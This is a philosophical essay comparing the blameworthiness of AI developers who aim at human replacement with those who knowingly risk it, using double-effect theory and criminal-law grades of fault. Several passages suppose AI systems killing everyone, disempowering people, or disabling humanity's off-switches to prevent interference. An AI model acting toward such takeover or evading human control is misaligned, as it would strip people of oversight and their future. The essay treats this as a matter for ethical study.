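# Intending Human Replacement by AI and Knowingly Risking It

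## The grades of fault and the meaning of replacement

Human replacement is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) systems take humanity's place. The systems might kill everyone, people might gradually die out, or people might live on without control of their future. Some people who build or promote advanced AI would welcome such an outcome. Others dread it and think it quite possible, but build advanced AI anyway. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have long compared people who aim at a harm with people who knowingly risk it, and their work offers a way to ask which kind of AI developer deserves more blame.

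Two hypothetical developers train the same kind of system on the same hardware with the same precautions, and either system may lead to AI replacing humanity. One developer, the aimer, wants replacement and builds his system to bring it about. The other, the risk-taker, hopes for new medicines and a richer world and would be appalled by replacement, but goes ahead despite believing there is a real chance of it.

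The aimer's real counterparts are successionists, people who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humankind. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at the symposium that AI could be just a tool for people, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that most of the room disagreed. Successionists seem to be few. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that only a small number of people hold the belief but they occupy "stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

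People who resemble the risk-taker are easier to find. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The estimate is his own, not his employer's, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he rates the risk from today's models as low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger is an imperfect match because his job is to reduce the danger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, described a closer match in the attitude of the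 company as a whole. He said its people understand the stakes, believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and so race on "despite the risk".

Elon Musk, whose companies build large AI models, is hard to classify. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reported that in July 2026 he put the odds of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20% and concluded that it is better to keep building and hope, since nobody can realistically stop the technology. This is very nearly the risk-taker's position. In October he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one). Torres (2026) records in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, while IBTimes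 UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he kept warning about safety. One sentence on social media is weak evidence of what someone is trying to achieve, and outsiders will rarely have much better evidence about any developer.

### What replacement could mean

What the aimer wants, and what the risk-taker gambles with, depends on the form that replacement takes.

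In its starkest form, replacement means that AI systems kill everyone. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling this "lights out for all of us". The ordinary vocabulary of homicide fits this case well, but even here someone who intends replacement need not intend the deaths. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) reproduces Samuel's definition, which describes people who would hand the world to AI "Even if that means we go extinct". Such a person wants the succession and accepts extinction as a consequence. Her attitude to the deaths may be much closer to the risk-taker's than her enthusiasm suggests, so an investigator would have to ask her about them separately.

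Humanity could also die out slowly, without anyone being killed. Altman wrote in 2017 that people might serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and "then fade into an evolutionary tree branch"; the other future he considered possible was a merger of people with machines. If birth rates fell for generations while machines took over the work, someone who aimed at this would intend the end of the human line without intending any particular person's death. Her victim would be harder to identify, because people already alive would live out their lives and those who would have followed would never exist. Her fault would also depend heavily on whether people had freely stopped having children or the machines had steered them into it.

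The merger that Altman mentioned does not clearly fit either form. Torres argues that many technologists who reject successionism still want "posthumans", transformed versions of people, to replace the biological species, and that this too is a wish for human extinction. Others would say that people who change a great deal have not gone extinct. A developer who hopes for a merger is an aimer in the sense used here only if the merger would leave nothing of the people who entered it.

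In the remaining form, people survive but lose control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handover", a vision common among AI researchers in San Francisco in which humanity cedes the direction of its future to a benevolent AI and lives on in comfort. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a transfer made "gently, and by choice". Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into it. Someone who aims for a handover thinks she is doing people good, and the complaint against her is more like the one against someone who seizes power than the one against a killer. People could also lose control without anyone intending it. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy.

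### Four grades of fault

Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The best-known list of these mental states has four entries and appears in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, completed in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. The list was meant to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains had no fixed meaning. England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence, and the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* lists the same four mental states.

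The table applies each of them to a driver who hits a pedestrian.

| Grade in the Code | The person's state of mind about the result | The driver | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is his "conscious object" | He steers at her because he wants to hurt her | Intention |
| Knowledge | He is aware that it is "practically certain" | Late for a flight, he drives through a packed crossing, wishing nobody harm but sure that he will hit someone | Intention, if the jury so finds |
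| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He overtakes on a blind bend, aware that someone may be there | Recklessness |
| Negligence | He is unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that he should have noticed | He reverses into the street without thinking to look | Negligence |

Under the Code, recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person. English law has no separate grade for a result that someone foresees as virtually certain but does not want. A jury may treat such a result as intended, which lawyers call oblique intention. The Code makes "intentionally" a synonym of "purposely", so the word has a broader meaning in English law than in the Code.

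Under this scheme, someone who aims at human replacement acts purposely. Someone who knowingly risks it is reckless if he cannot justify the risk, though he would say he can. A developer who had never thought about the risk would be at most negligent, but it has become hard to believe that anyone at a leading AI company hasn't thought about it. The National Memo's *If Tech Bro Sam Altman 'Drives Drunk,' Let Him Face Criminal Prosecution* compares AI executives to drunk drivers, the standard example of people who go to prison without having wished anyone harm. It warns of hacked traffic systems and falsified drug trials, which it considers far likelier than extinction.

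The Code attaches a state of mind to each element of an offence. This matters for developers because one person can hold different attitudes to different forms of replacement. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who said of permanent human disempowerment, "It's not my preferred outcome", but who thought superintelligence was unstoppable and saw no other future for humanity. He was more afraid that everyone might die. If he means what he says, he knows that people will lose control but only risks their deaths. An aimer who wants a handover but is terrified of extinction is purposeful about the loss of control and, at worst, reckless about killing.

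A higher grade of fault does not always mean greater danger. Knowledge requires practical certainty, but purpose has no minimum probability. Someone who shoots at an enemy from so far away that he will almost surely miss still acts purposely. In the 1970s case *R v Mohan*, the English Court of Appeal described intention as a decision to bring about a result so far as it lies within the person's power. Someone who tries to replace humanity with a one in a hundred chance of success therefore has a higher grade of fault than someone who knowingly takes a one in three risk of replacing it.

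### Why the law ranks them

The Code ranks these states of mind, so that proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of either satisfies a requirement of recklessness. Where a statute names no state of mind, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough, but negligence is not. By default, then, both a person who aims at a harm and a person who consciously takes an unjustifiable risk of it can be guilty. The difference between them has practical weight in homicide, where the Code treats purposeful and knowing killings as murder and most reckless killings as the lesser crime of manslaughter.

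Part of the reason is choice. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the traditional view that criminal punishment is severe and society generally reserves it for people who did wrong deliberately. A reckless driver saw the danger and chose not to slow down, while a negligent driver never noticed it. This explains why recklessness is treated as worse than negligence, but it does little to distinguish knowingly risking harm from intending it, since in both cases the person sees the danger and chooses to go on.

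The two developers differ in what they are trying to do. A person who acts purposely adjusts his conduct to make the harm happen, and if it doesn't happen, he has a reason to try again. Suppose both developers' systems turn out docile and useful. The developer who only risked replacement is pleased, but the one who intended it has failed, and she starts on a more powerful system. She is therefore the more dangerous person to leave at liberty. She also shows an attitude to other people that the risk-taker lacks, because she treats their survival, or their control over their lives, as an obstacle or at least as something to give up.

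The argument from danger is weaker for AI developers than for ordinary criminals, however. A developer who knowingly risks replacement in a commercial race also moves on to more powerful systems, because his rivals are doing so and docile results encourage him. He may take the same gamble as often as a developer who intends replacement, and then only the difference in attitude supports ranking intent as the worse fault. Philosophers disagree about how much such a difference matters morally, most famously over the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm it would be wrong to cause as an end or means may sometimes be acceptable as a foreseen side effect.

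### Wrong, blameworthy, unlawful

Calling the aimer "worse" could mean several things. Her act might be impermissible while his is permissible. The two acts might be equally wrong, but she might deserve more blame. Or she might have broken a law that he has not.

An act can be wrong, blameworthy or illegal without being all three. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled does something she ought not to do, but no sensible person would blame her. A driver who speeds because his speedometer reads low still gets fined, and the Code lets legislatures punish minor violations without proof of fault. Many blameworthy acts, such as abandoning a friend in trouble, are not forbidden by any statute.

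Whether either developer may train the system depends first on how dangerous it is. If training exposes everyone to a risk that nobody has the right to impose, the risk-taker's good hopes do not make it acceptable. If the danger is small enough that he may proceed, it is less obvious that the aimer must stop, since she is doing the same thing with the same effects. How much blame each deserves depends more clearly on their states of mind.

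Legal liability also depends on factors such as proof, juries and the wording of statutes. After a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives had known of the flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, and charged the distracted backup driver. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings about them, and the state's supreme court held that murder of this kind requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. Just Security, which recounts all three cases, concludes that liability depends on how predictable the specific harm was and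 how the defendant responded to warnings. It adds that nobody yet knows how courts will treat generative AI.

Courts mostly judge killings after the fact, but if AI kills everyone, no court will be left to do so. Kang (2026), in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, considers whether anyone could sue beforehand. In criminal law, the aimer is more exposed to prosecution at that stage than the risk-taker, because the crime of attempt generally requires intent. A prosecutor could at least argue that the aimer was attempting murder, if she wanted people dead and training a system came close enough to the act. The prosecutor could hardly argue this about the risk-taker, who would have to have broken some rule against endangering others.

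Criminal law is useful here mainly as a detailed theory of blame. For centuries judges have had to decide real cases, and give reasons, about what separates wanting a death from expecting it or not caring about it. Their decisions about bombs, cars and bank accounts are analogies that don't bind a court deciding about AI, but they can show which differences between a person who aims at human replacement and one who knowingly risks it have mattered to careful people, and why. We still need to settle whether she is worse than he is, by how much, and why. Her act may be wrong where his is not, she may deserve more blame for the same act, or she may be the only one who could be convicted.

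## Two bombers: aiming at deaths or foreseeing them

Philosophers usually explain the difference between aiming at a harm and merely accepting it with two wartime pilots. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes Michael Bratman's version, in which both pilots want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. The terror bomber plans to hit a school, because killing the children will terrify the population. The tactical bomber, whom some writers call strategic, plans to hit a munitions plant, knowing that the children in the school next to it will die. He has worried a good deal about their deaths and decided that the harm to the enemy from losing the plant outweighs them. Both raids kill the same number of children, with the same certainty.

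According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, people widely agree that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may go ahead. Di Nucci disagrees, and reports that he found no evidence for this intuition when he tested it experimentally.

The example has a basis in the Second World War. In June 1940, British orders required bomber crews to identify particular targets and aim at them. By November, on Di Nucci's account, Bomber Command was telling crews to aim at the centre of a city, and an official publication of the period referred to breaking the morale of the German people. Writers on ethics were already discussing these raids in terms of double effect during the war.

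Like the two pilots, the two AI developers do the same thing as each other, with the same prospects. But the pilots are sure that people will die, while the developers believe only that there is a real chance of it, and this difference will matter later.

### From self-defence to four conditions

The doctrine of double effect grew out of an argument about self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life, since such killing springs from excessive self-love. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is not part of that intention. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his purpose.

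Later Catholic moralists turned this into a test for all sorts of acts with a good and a bad effect. In 1949 Joseph Mangan gave the formulation that philosophers still quote. A person may do such an act if four things are true at once:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about.
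4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The tactical bomber can meet the first three conditions. Bombing a munitions plant in a just war is a legitimate act, he wants the plant destroyed, and the children's deaths do not help destroy it. His raid would succeed even if the school were empty, whereas the terror bomber's would fail because it depends on the deaths, so the terror bomber does not meet the second and third conditions. Whether the tactical bomber meets the fourth depends on how important the plant is.

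Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, argued in 1977 that soldiers owe bystanders more than this. Someone who foresees that he will kill bystanders must accept extra risk himself, or give up part of the benefit, to kill fewer of them. The pilot might fly lower to aim better, although this exposes him to anti-aircraft fire, or wait until the children have gone home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the argument convincing, and points to customary rules of war that require armies to take constant care, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and move civilians away from military targets where they can.

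### What the risk-taker still has to show

The developer who does not want replacement appears to meet the first condition, because training a large AI model seems to be a neutral act. An opponent might answer that his act is really exposing everyone alive to a chance of death. Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's warning that nobody can pick one description of what he does and thereby exclude the others. But if every foreseen harm counted as part of the act, the tactical bomber would also fail the first condition, and the other conditions would be unnecessary. It is fairer to count the danger under the fourth condition, so both developers pass the first.

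The risk-taker also meets the second and third. He wants new medicines and a richer world, and he expects them to come from the system's research. Nobody's death or loss of control helps produce them. Gould takes a useful check from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who intends a result chooses his actions by whether they contribute to it and keeps track of his success. If humanity is still in charge in fifty years, the risk-taker will not think his plan has gone wrong.

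His feelings are a less reliable check. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that a tactical bomber may welcome the civilian deaths he foresees, while a terror bomber may regret the deaths he plans. A developer who builds AI only for the salary therefore does not aim at human replacement, even if it would delight him, whereas a developer who plans humanity's removal does, even if he grieves over it.

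Causing a death can be wrong even when the agent foresees it without intending it. People often suppose otherwise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a misinterpretation of double effect. It gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may sincerely want only to relieve the pain, but that is not nearly a good enough reason to kill the patient.

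Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, makes the same point about bombing. A pilot who hits a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city does wrong even if he intends no civilian deaths. Moschella holds that goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure, so she doesn't think proportionality is a matter of weighing lives against benefits. She asks instead whether the agent is being fair, and tests this with the Golden Rule by asking whether the commander would still bomb the factory if it stood beside a camp full of prisoners from his own army.

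A developer can similarly ask himself whether he would accept the same gamble with his own family's lives if a foreign company were taking it for benefits he valued less. Some developers race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, which suggests that they would not accept it. They could reply that they object to their rivals' carelessness and would tolerate an equally careful competitor, but this reply holds only if they really are more careful than their rivals.

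Uncertainty somewhat strengthens the risk-taker's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Cataldo, who writes on Catholic health care, lists the certainty of the bad effect among the factors relevant to the tradition's fourth condition. A one in ten chance of killing people is easier to justify than a certainty of killing the same people. But the risk-taker's bad outcome includes everyone, and it is hard to say what good could justify even a small chance of that.

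Some developers would compare themselves to rescuers rather than bombers. A parent throws a child from the window of a burning building, knowing that the fall may kill him. A surgeon performs an operation that a dying patient may not survive. A developer may likewise argue that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, so he lowers the danger by building it first and more carefully. Defenders of double effect have said that such rescuers foresee the risk without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia disagrees, because exposing the patient to a smaller risk is the surgeon's means of saving him from a larger one. If that is right, the surgeon is justified instead because the operation improves the patient's chances. The developer's comparison then depends on whether his joining the race improves everyone's chances, and his good intentions are no evidence that it does.

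The risk-taker must also meet Walzer's demand. He might have to delay a release, spend heavily on testing or let a competitor overtake him, and he would have to make a real sacrifice in doing so. Continuing to build and hoping for the best, as Elon Musk proposed in July 2026, would not be enough. A public warning also counts for less here than in war, because people who hear that AI may kill everyone have nowhere to go, whereas civilians who hear that the munitions plant is a target can leave the district. In the running example both developers take the same precautions, so if these fall short, the risk-taker fails as the aimer does.

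Even a risk-taker who met every condition would still be responsible for the result. Gould stresses that double effect concerns whether an act is permissible, and that an agent remains responsible for the harm he knowingly causes. He notes that even permissible injuries call for reparation. Reparation would be impossible after the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to receive it.

### Goal, means or side effect

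It seems obvious that the aimer fails where the risk-taker passes, but that depends on what part humanity's end plays in her plan.

It might be her goal. If she believes that people are a blight and that the universe would be better without them, she intends the bad effect for its own sake and fails the second condition outright. Hardly anyone needs the doctrine to reach this verdict. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) describes the view that causing harm as an end in itself is wrong, except perhaps when the victim deserves it, as relatively uncontroversial. Philosophers normally use double effect to judge people whose ends are good.

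Replacement might instead be her means. She wants a civilisation of wiser and happier minds, and thinks it cannot start while people occupy the land, use the electricity and can switch the machines off. At one stage of her plan, the machines remove people or take these powers away from them. This makes her like the terror bomber. She fails the third condition because her plan would stall if people stayed where they were. She also fails the second, because someone who chooses a means intends it.

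A third aimer expects humanity to disappear only as a side effect. She wants better minds to exist and spread through the galaxy, thinks people probably won't survive this, and accepts that. Many successionists may be like her, since the definition quoted earlier covers people who merely accept extinction. If humanity unexpectedly flourished alongside the machines, she would still have everything she wanted. She therefore passes the second and third conditions, as the risk-taker does.

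Only the fourth condition is left to distinguish them. The risk-taker can say that he hopes to cure and enrich the same people he endangers. The third aimer asks people to bear the loss so that other beings can benefit, which makes it harder for her to pass Moschella's test of fairness. This difference is real, but it concerns who gains and who loses, and it would remain even if neither developer intended any harm.

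The risk-taker's advantage over the second aimer may also be partly luck. Bratman notes that his story leaves open whether the tactical bomber would have bombed the school on purpose if that had been the only useful raid available. Di Nucci takes this as an objection to the doctrine, since the tactical bomber may be innocent only because he had another target. One could ask whether the risk-taker would still build AI if removing humanity were the only way to get new medicines. If he would, he and the second aimer differ mainly in what they believe about how AI will produce its benefits.

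### The closeness problem

A legalistic aimer could go further and argue that perhaps no aimer ever needs to intend harm, if she describes her plan precisely enough.

The example that made this worry famous comes from Philippa Foot, and *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reproduces the passage. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, water is rising behind him, and the party trapped inside has a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines the explorers arguing that his death would be a mere side effect, since they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought this ridiculous and expected defenders of the doctrine to agree. But she saw that they would have trouble explaining how close a harm must be to what someone literally aims at before it counts as part of the aim.

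Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the doctrine, then applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber. This pilot needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. His strategy would still have worked if they came back to life after the war, so he can claim to intend only their apparent deaths. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised the problem with real operations. Catholic teaching permits a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, knowing that the fetus will die, but has traditionally forbidden him to crush a fetus's skull to save her. Hart asked why the second surgeon could not say that he intended only to clear a dangerous blockage.

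The aimer can describe her intentions in the same way. She can say she intends only to free the land for solar panels and to stop the off-switches from working so that nobody interferes.

One response is to widen the notion of intention to include whatever is bound up with the plan. Delaney once suggested that people choose some effects as part of a package, and that they intend the whole package when it includes a harm that was a strong reason against acting. He later saw that this would mean the tactical bomber intends the deaths of the children near the munitions plant, since they are also a strong reason against bombing it. The same view might also imply that someone who knowingly risks a harm, and takes the danger seriously, intends that harm. Delaney now considers the problem technically intractable and thinks that people have to rely on judgment in hard cases.

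Moschella accepts the narrow notion instead. She holds that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to muffle the blast, not to die, and that someone who pushes a heavy man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people intends only to block the trolley. She still condemns the push because she thinks it unfair to force this on the man. Her view is consistent, but it leaves the fourth condition to rule out many acts that the second and third would otherwise rule out, and the risk-taker can be faulted under the fourth condition too.

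Other defenders admit that this is awkward. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) explains that if intentions are fine-grained, an agent in almost any situation need not intend harm, and that it has proved difficult to specify what counts as too close. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* puts the objection as a dilemma and argues that nobody has solved it.

The aimer has less scope than the terror bomber to deny intending the harm, though, because of what "replacement" means. AI systems could run the world without anyone dying, so she can consistently intend that they run it without intending any deaths. But they cannot take humanity's place while humanity keeps it. A landlord who intends a new tenant to have sole use of a flat intends the old tenant to be out of it, even if he says he has nothing against the old tenant. If the aimer wants replacement, she intends that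 people lose their position, and she can plausibly deny intending only what happens to them afterwards. The third aimer, who wants only that better minds exist, can also deny intending the loss of position, but then it is doubtful that she wants replacement at all.

### People as material and people in the way

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) replaces the question of whether an agent intends harm with a distinction between two ways of harming people. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly through it. In indirect agency, he either intends no such involvement or what he intends does not contribute to their harm. The doctrine of double effect then holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

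Quinn's account covers Bennett's terror bomber, who may not need the civilians dead but does intend his bombs to hit them, which is how they die. The tactical bomber doesn't intend anything to happen to the children. Quinn gives a loosely Kantian explanation of why this matters. The direct agent offensively presumes that his victims are available for his purposes.

The definition covers some people it shouldn't. Fischer and colleagues describe Jack, who wants Sam out of the library so he can ask Mary for a date. He lures Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, but nobody would class Jack with the terror bomber.

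Quinn applied his test only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan challenged this restriction with a pair of cases that resemble those of the two developers. In the first, a man asks his wealthy uncle to go out into a storm and close the car windows, ignoring a one in a million chance of lightning, and the uncle is struck and killed. In the second, he makes the same request hoping that lightning will kill his uncle and he will inherit. The risk and the causal story are identical, and asking someone to close a car window violates no right, so on Quinn's version the second request is no worse than the first. McMahan thinks that the difference in intention transforms the morality of the act, though he adds in a note that it need not make the nephew a murderer.

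Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless answered both kinds of criticism in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014). They keep Quinn's two forms of agency but limit the doctrine to harm that the agent foresees, which excuses Jack. They also argue that a person's right not to be caught up in someone's plans is independent, whereas Quinn thought it gained force only when the act already violated another right. If so, there can be an objection to the nephew's plan even though he asked for nothing improper, provided that hoping for a one in a million accident counts as foreseeing it.

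When humans are simply in the way, and the aimer's machines must move them off the land or disable their power to interfere, she intends to do something to them as part of her plan. Quinn's test counts this as direct agency, as it does when the explorers blast the man out of the cave. Quinn's explanation fits this case less well than the terror bomber's, since the aimer does not want to make use of people and would have been happier if they had never existed. Still, she treats them as something to arrange to suit her purposes.

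Now suppose that no step of the plan concerns people. The machines cover the planet with power stations and factories, and people die as field mice do when a farmer ploughs. The builder intends nothing for them, so this is indirect agency, and she belongs with the tactical bomber. Strangely, she gets the milder classification because people mattered too little to appear in her plan.

A case that Mark Johnston and David Lewis devised independently shows that the problem is general. A pilot explodes a huge bomb over a city so that enemy commanders will see the flash on their screens and surrender. The inhabitants' deaths play no part in the plan, but, as Delaney says, the raid seems much more like terror bombing than like an attack on a factory. Anyone who relies on Quinn's test has to condemn both the pilot and the builder for lacking a proportionate reason.

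Under McMahan's own, broader revision, an act is direct agency if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause serious harm or a high probability of it. An aimer who intends only that people lose control, but believes that their deaths will probably follow, is then a direct agent with respect to the deaths as well. Some risk-takers may also be direct agents, such as a developer who intends everyone to depend on his system for power, food and medicine while believing that such dependence carries a high chance of catastrophe. McMahan does not specify what counts as a high probability, but one in ten is far higher than the uncle's one in a million. The builder who never thinks about people is still not a direct agent, because she intends no effect on them.

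### Replacement without killing

All these tests assume that everyone can recognise the bad effect. In the bomber cases it is a dead child. If AI takes over and people live on, someone who aims at this outcome may deny that there is any bad effect.

Suppose she wants to hand control to a benevolent AI. If losing control is a harm, she appears to fail the third condition, because the AI can steer the world only if people stop steering it. She will answer that losing control is a benefit.

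Doctors who treat dying patients meet a similar disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a patient regards a quicker death as a benefit, and the doctor agrees, double effect does not apply, because there is no harm to excuse. If the patient would like a few more days with his family, the doctor may not decide for him that an early death would be merciful. An aimer who hands over everyone's future for their own good is like a doctor who makes that decision, unless people have agreed to it. McMahan lists consent among the factors that can cancel the usual objection to direct agency. It is hard to say what would count as humanity's consent, or whether a majority could give it for the rest.

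A successionist might borrow another argument from McMahan's list. Summoning someone for jury duty deliberately restricts her freedom, but it is not wrong, because serving is her duty. A successionist who believed that humanity had a duty to make way for better minds could argue the same about replacement. She would first have to establish that duty, which would be far more demanding than a juror's, since a juror gets her freedom back when the trial ends.

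Versions of the doctrine also treat control differently. Moschella says nobody may intentionally damage certain goods, including life, knowledge, friendship, integrity, and excellence in work and play. She does not name self-government, so to condemn a handover of control she would have to show that it damaged one of the goods she does name, or that it was unfair. Quinn's version requires a right, and a right to take part in deciding one's own future is a natural candidate. If people have that right, both the aimer and a risk-taker whose products gradually strip them of control infringe it, and on Quinn's view intending the loss would make the aimer's wrong more serious.

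If humanity dies out because people stop having children, there is no obvious victim, so someone who aimed at human replacement but merely waited for this to happen would be hard to fault under any of these tests. If she built machines to steer people away from parenthood, she would be using living people for her purposes, and their lost chance of having children would be a harm she intended.

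## Two laboratories with one plan: wrong acts and blameworthy agents

Suppose the two developers now run laboratories with identical designs, chips and safeguards. A training run has the same chance of ending in human replacement at either laboratory, and the same chance of leading to new medicines. The aimer hopes for replacement and the risk-taker dreads it. Both apply to a regulator for a licence. May the regulator stop only the aimer?

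Anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect as it stands seems committed to saying that she may not train her system and that he may, if the benefits are great enough. Many philosophers object that intentions affect how much blame an agent deserves, while facts about the world determine what the agent may do. McMahan (2009), who defends the doctrine in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, estimated there that forty years of criticism had probably made it a minority position among moral philosophers.

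### A pilot asks for advice

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. A believer in double effect would have to answer that the pilot may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson found this absurd, because the pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he will not learn about them by examining his own mind.

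Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her, since she needs it to live. He will still be gravely at fault if he does, because he will be trying to kill her. Thomson concludes that a person can be at fault for doing something permissible.

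On this view the regulator should examine the design and the odds, ignore the two leaders' hopes, and license both laboratories or neither.

Alfred's case is easier than the aimer's, because his wife will die without the cure. Nobody depends on the aimer's laboratory in that way, since the risk-taker's would produce the same medicines. The public would lose little if the regulator stopped her, but it would lose just as little if the regulator stopped the risk-taker and licensed her, so this gives the regulator no reason to choose one over the other.

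Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, agreed with Thomson and tried to explain why so many people think otherwise. According to Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, his explanation is that people confuse whether one may do something, a question asked before acting, with whether the agent decided in the right way. For Scanlon, an act is permissible if some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who does what he should by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does it only for the good publicity, which is a contemptible reason.

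Scanlon therefore needs another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong. In his exchange with Dancy, he says it is wrong because its benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. On this view, a principle that allows one laboratory's training run also allows the other's, because people outside the laboratories face the same danger from both runs and stand to gain the same medicines.

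Scanlon does let intentions affect permissibility indirectly. If a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit her money, he wrongs her by misleading her. He also wrongs her if she is generous only because she assumes he cares, and he takes advantage of her mistake. An aimer who hides her hopes similarly wrongs engineers who join her laboratory believing that she wants to keep people in charge. She may not recruit them on that understanding, though the risk-taker may. This makes her recruiting wrong, but not her training run, and she could put it right by telling the engineers the truth.

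### Whether an aim can make the act wrong

McMahan thinks Thomson misdescribed the advice. Someone who sincerely wants to know whether he may drop the bombs usually has not yet settled on a reason. A terror bomber who already has a reason wants to know whether he may drop them for that reason, and everyone agrees that terrorising the enemy does not justify killing children. Similarly, an aimer who asked whether she may train a system in order to end human control would be told no. If she then asked whether she may simply train it, McMahan would answer that she could train it for an acceptable reason, and that her unwillingness to do so does not make her other options permissible.

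Scanlon responds that people cannot choose what they see as a reason. The aimer can choose whether to start the run, but she cannot decide to care more about medicine than about succession. McMahan replies with the case of a man who could easily save a stranger but doesn't care about her at all. If he cannot choose to see her need as a reason, and permissibility covers only what people can choose, he does nothing wrong by letting her die. Lillehammer adds that people also settle on means by judging what there is reason to do. If decisions reached in this way are not real choices, hardly any act taken as a means could be impermissible. These are good objections to Scanlon's argument, but they do not help a regulator much, because a regulator could not check whether the aimer had changed her mind.

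FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect by distinguishing types of act from tokens. Training a model of a given design is a type, which anyone might do, and the aimer's training it next Tuesday is a token. He argues that Thomson and others have misunderstood the role of intention in the doctrine, which does not make permissibility depend on a particular agent's character. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, also appeals to the intentions someone might have rather than those the agent actually has. If permissibility depends on whether some good plan for the act is available, the risk-taker's plan makes it permissible to train the system, provided the danger is proportionate. The aimer may then train it too, because she could have acted on the same plan. This version avoids Thomson's absurdity by giving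 up the verdict that the aimer may not do what the risk-taker may. It would still forbid running a program whose only use was to disable every off-switch in the world, since no one could run it without intending that people lose control.

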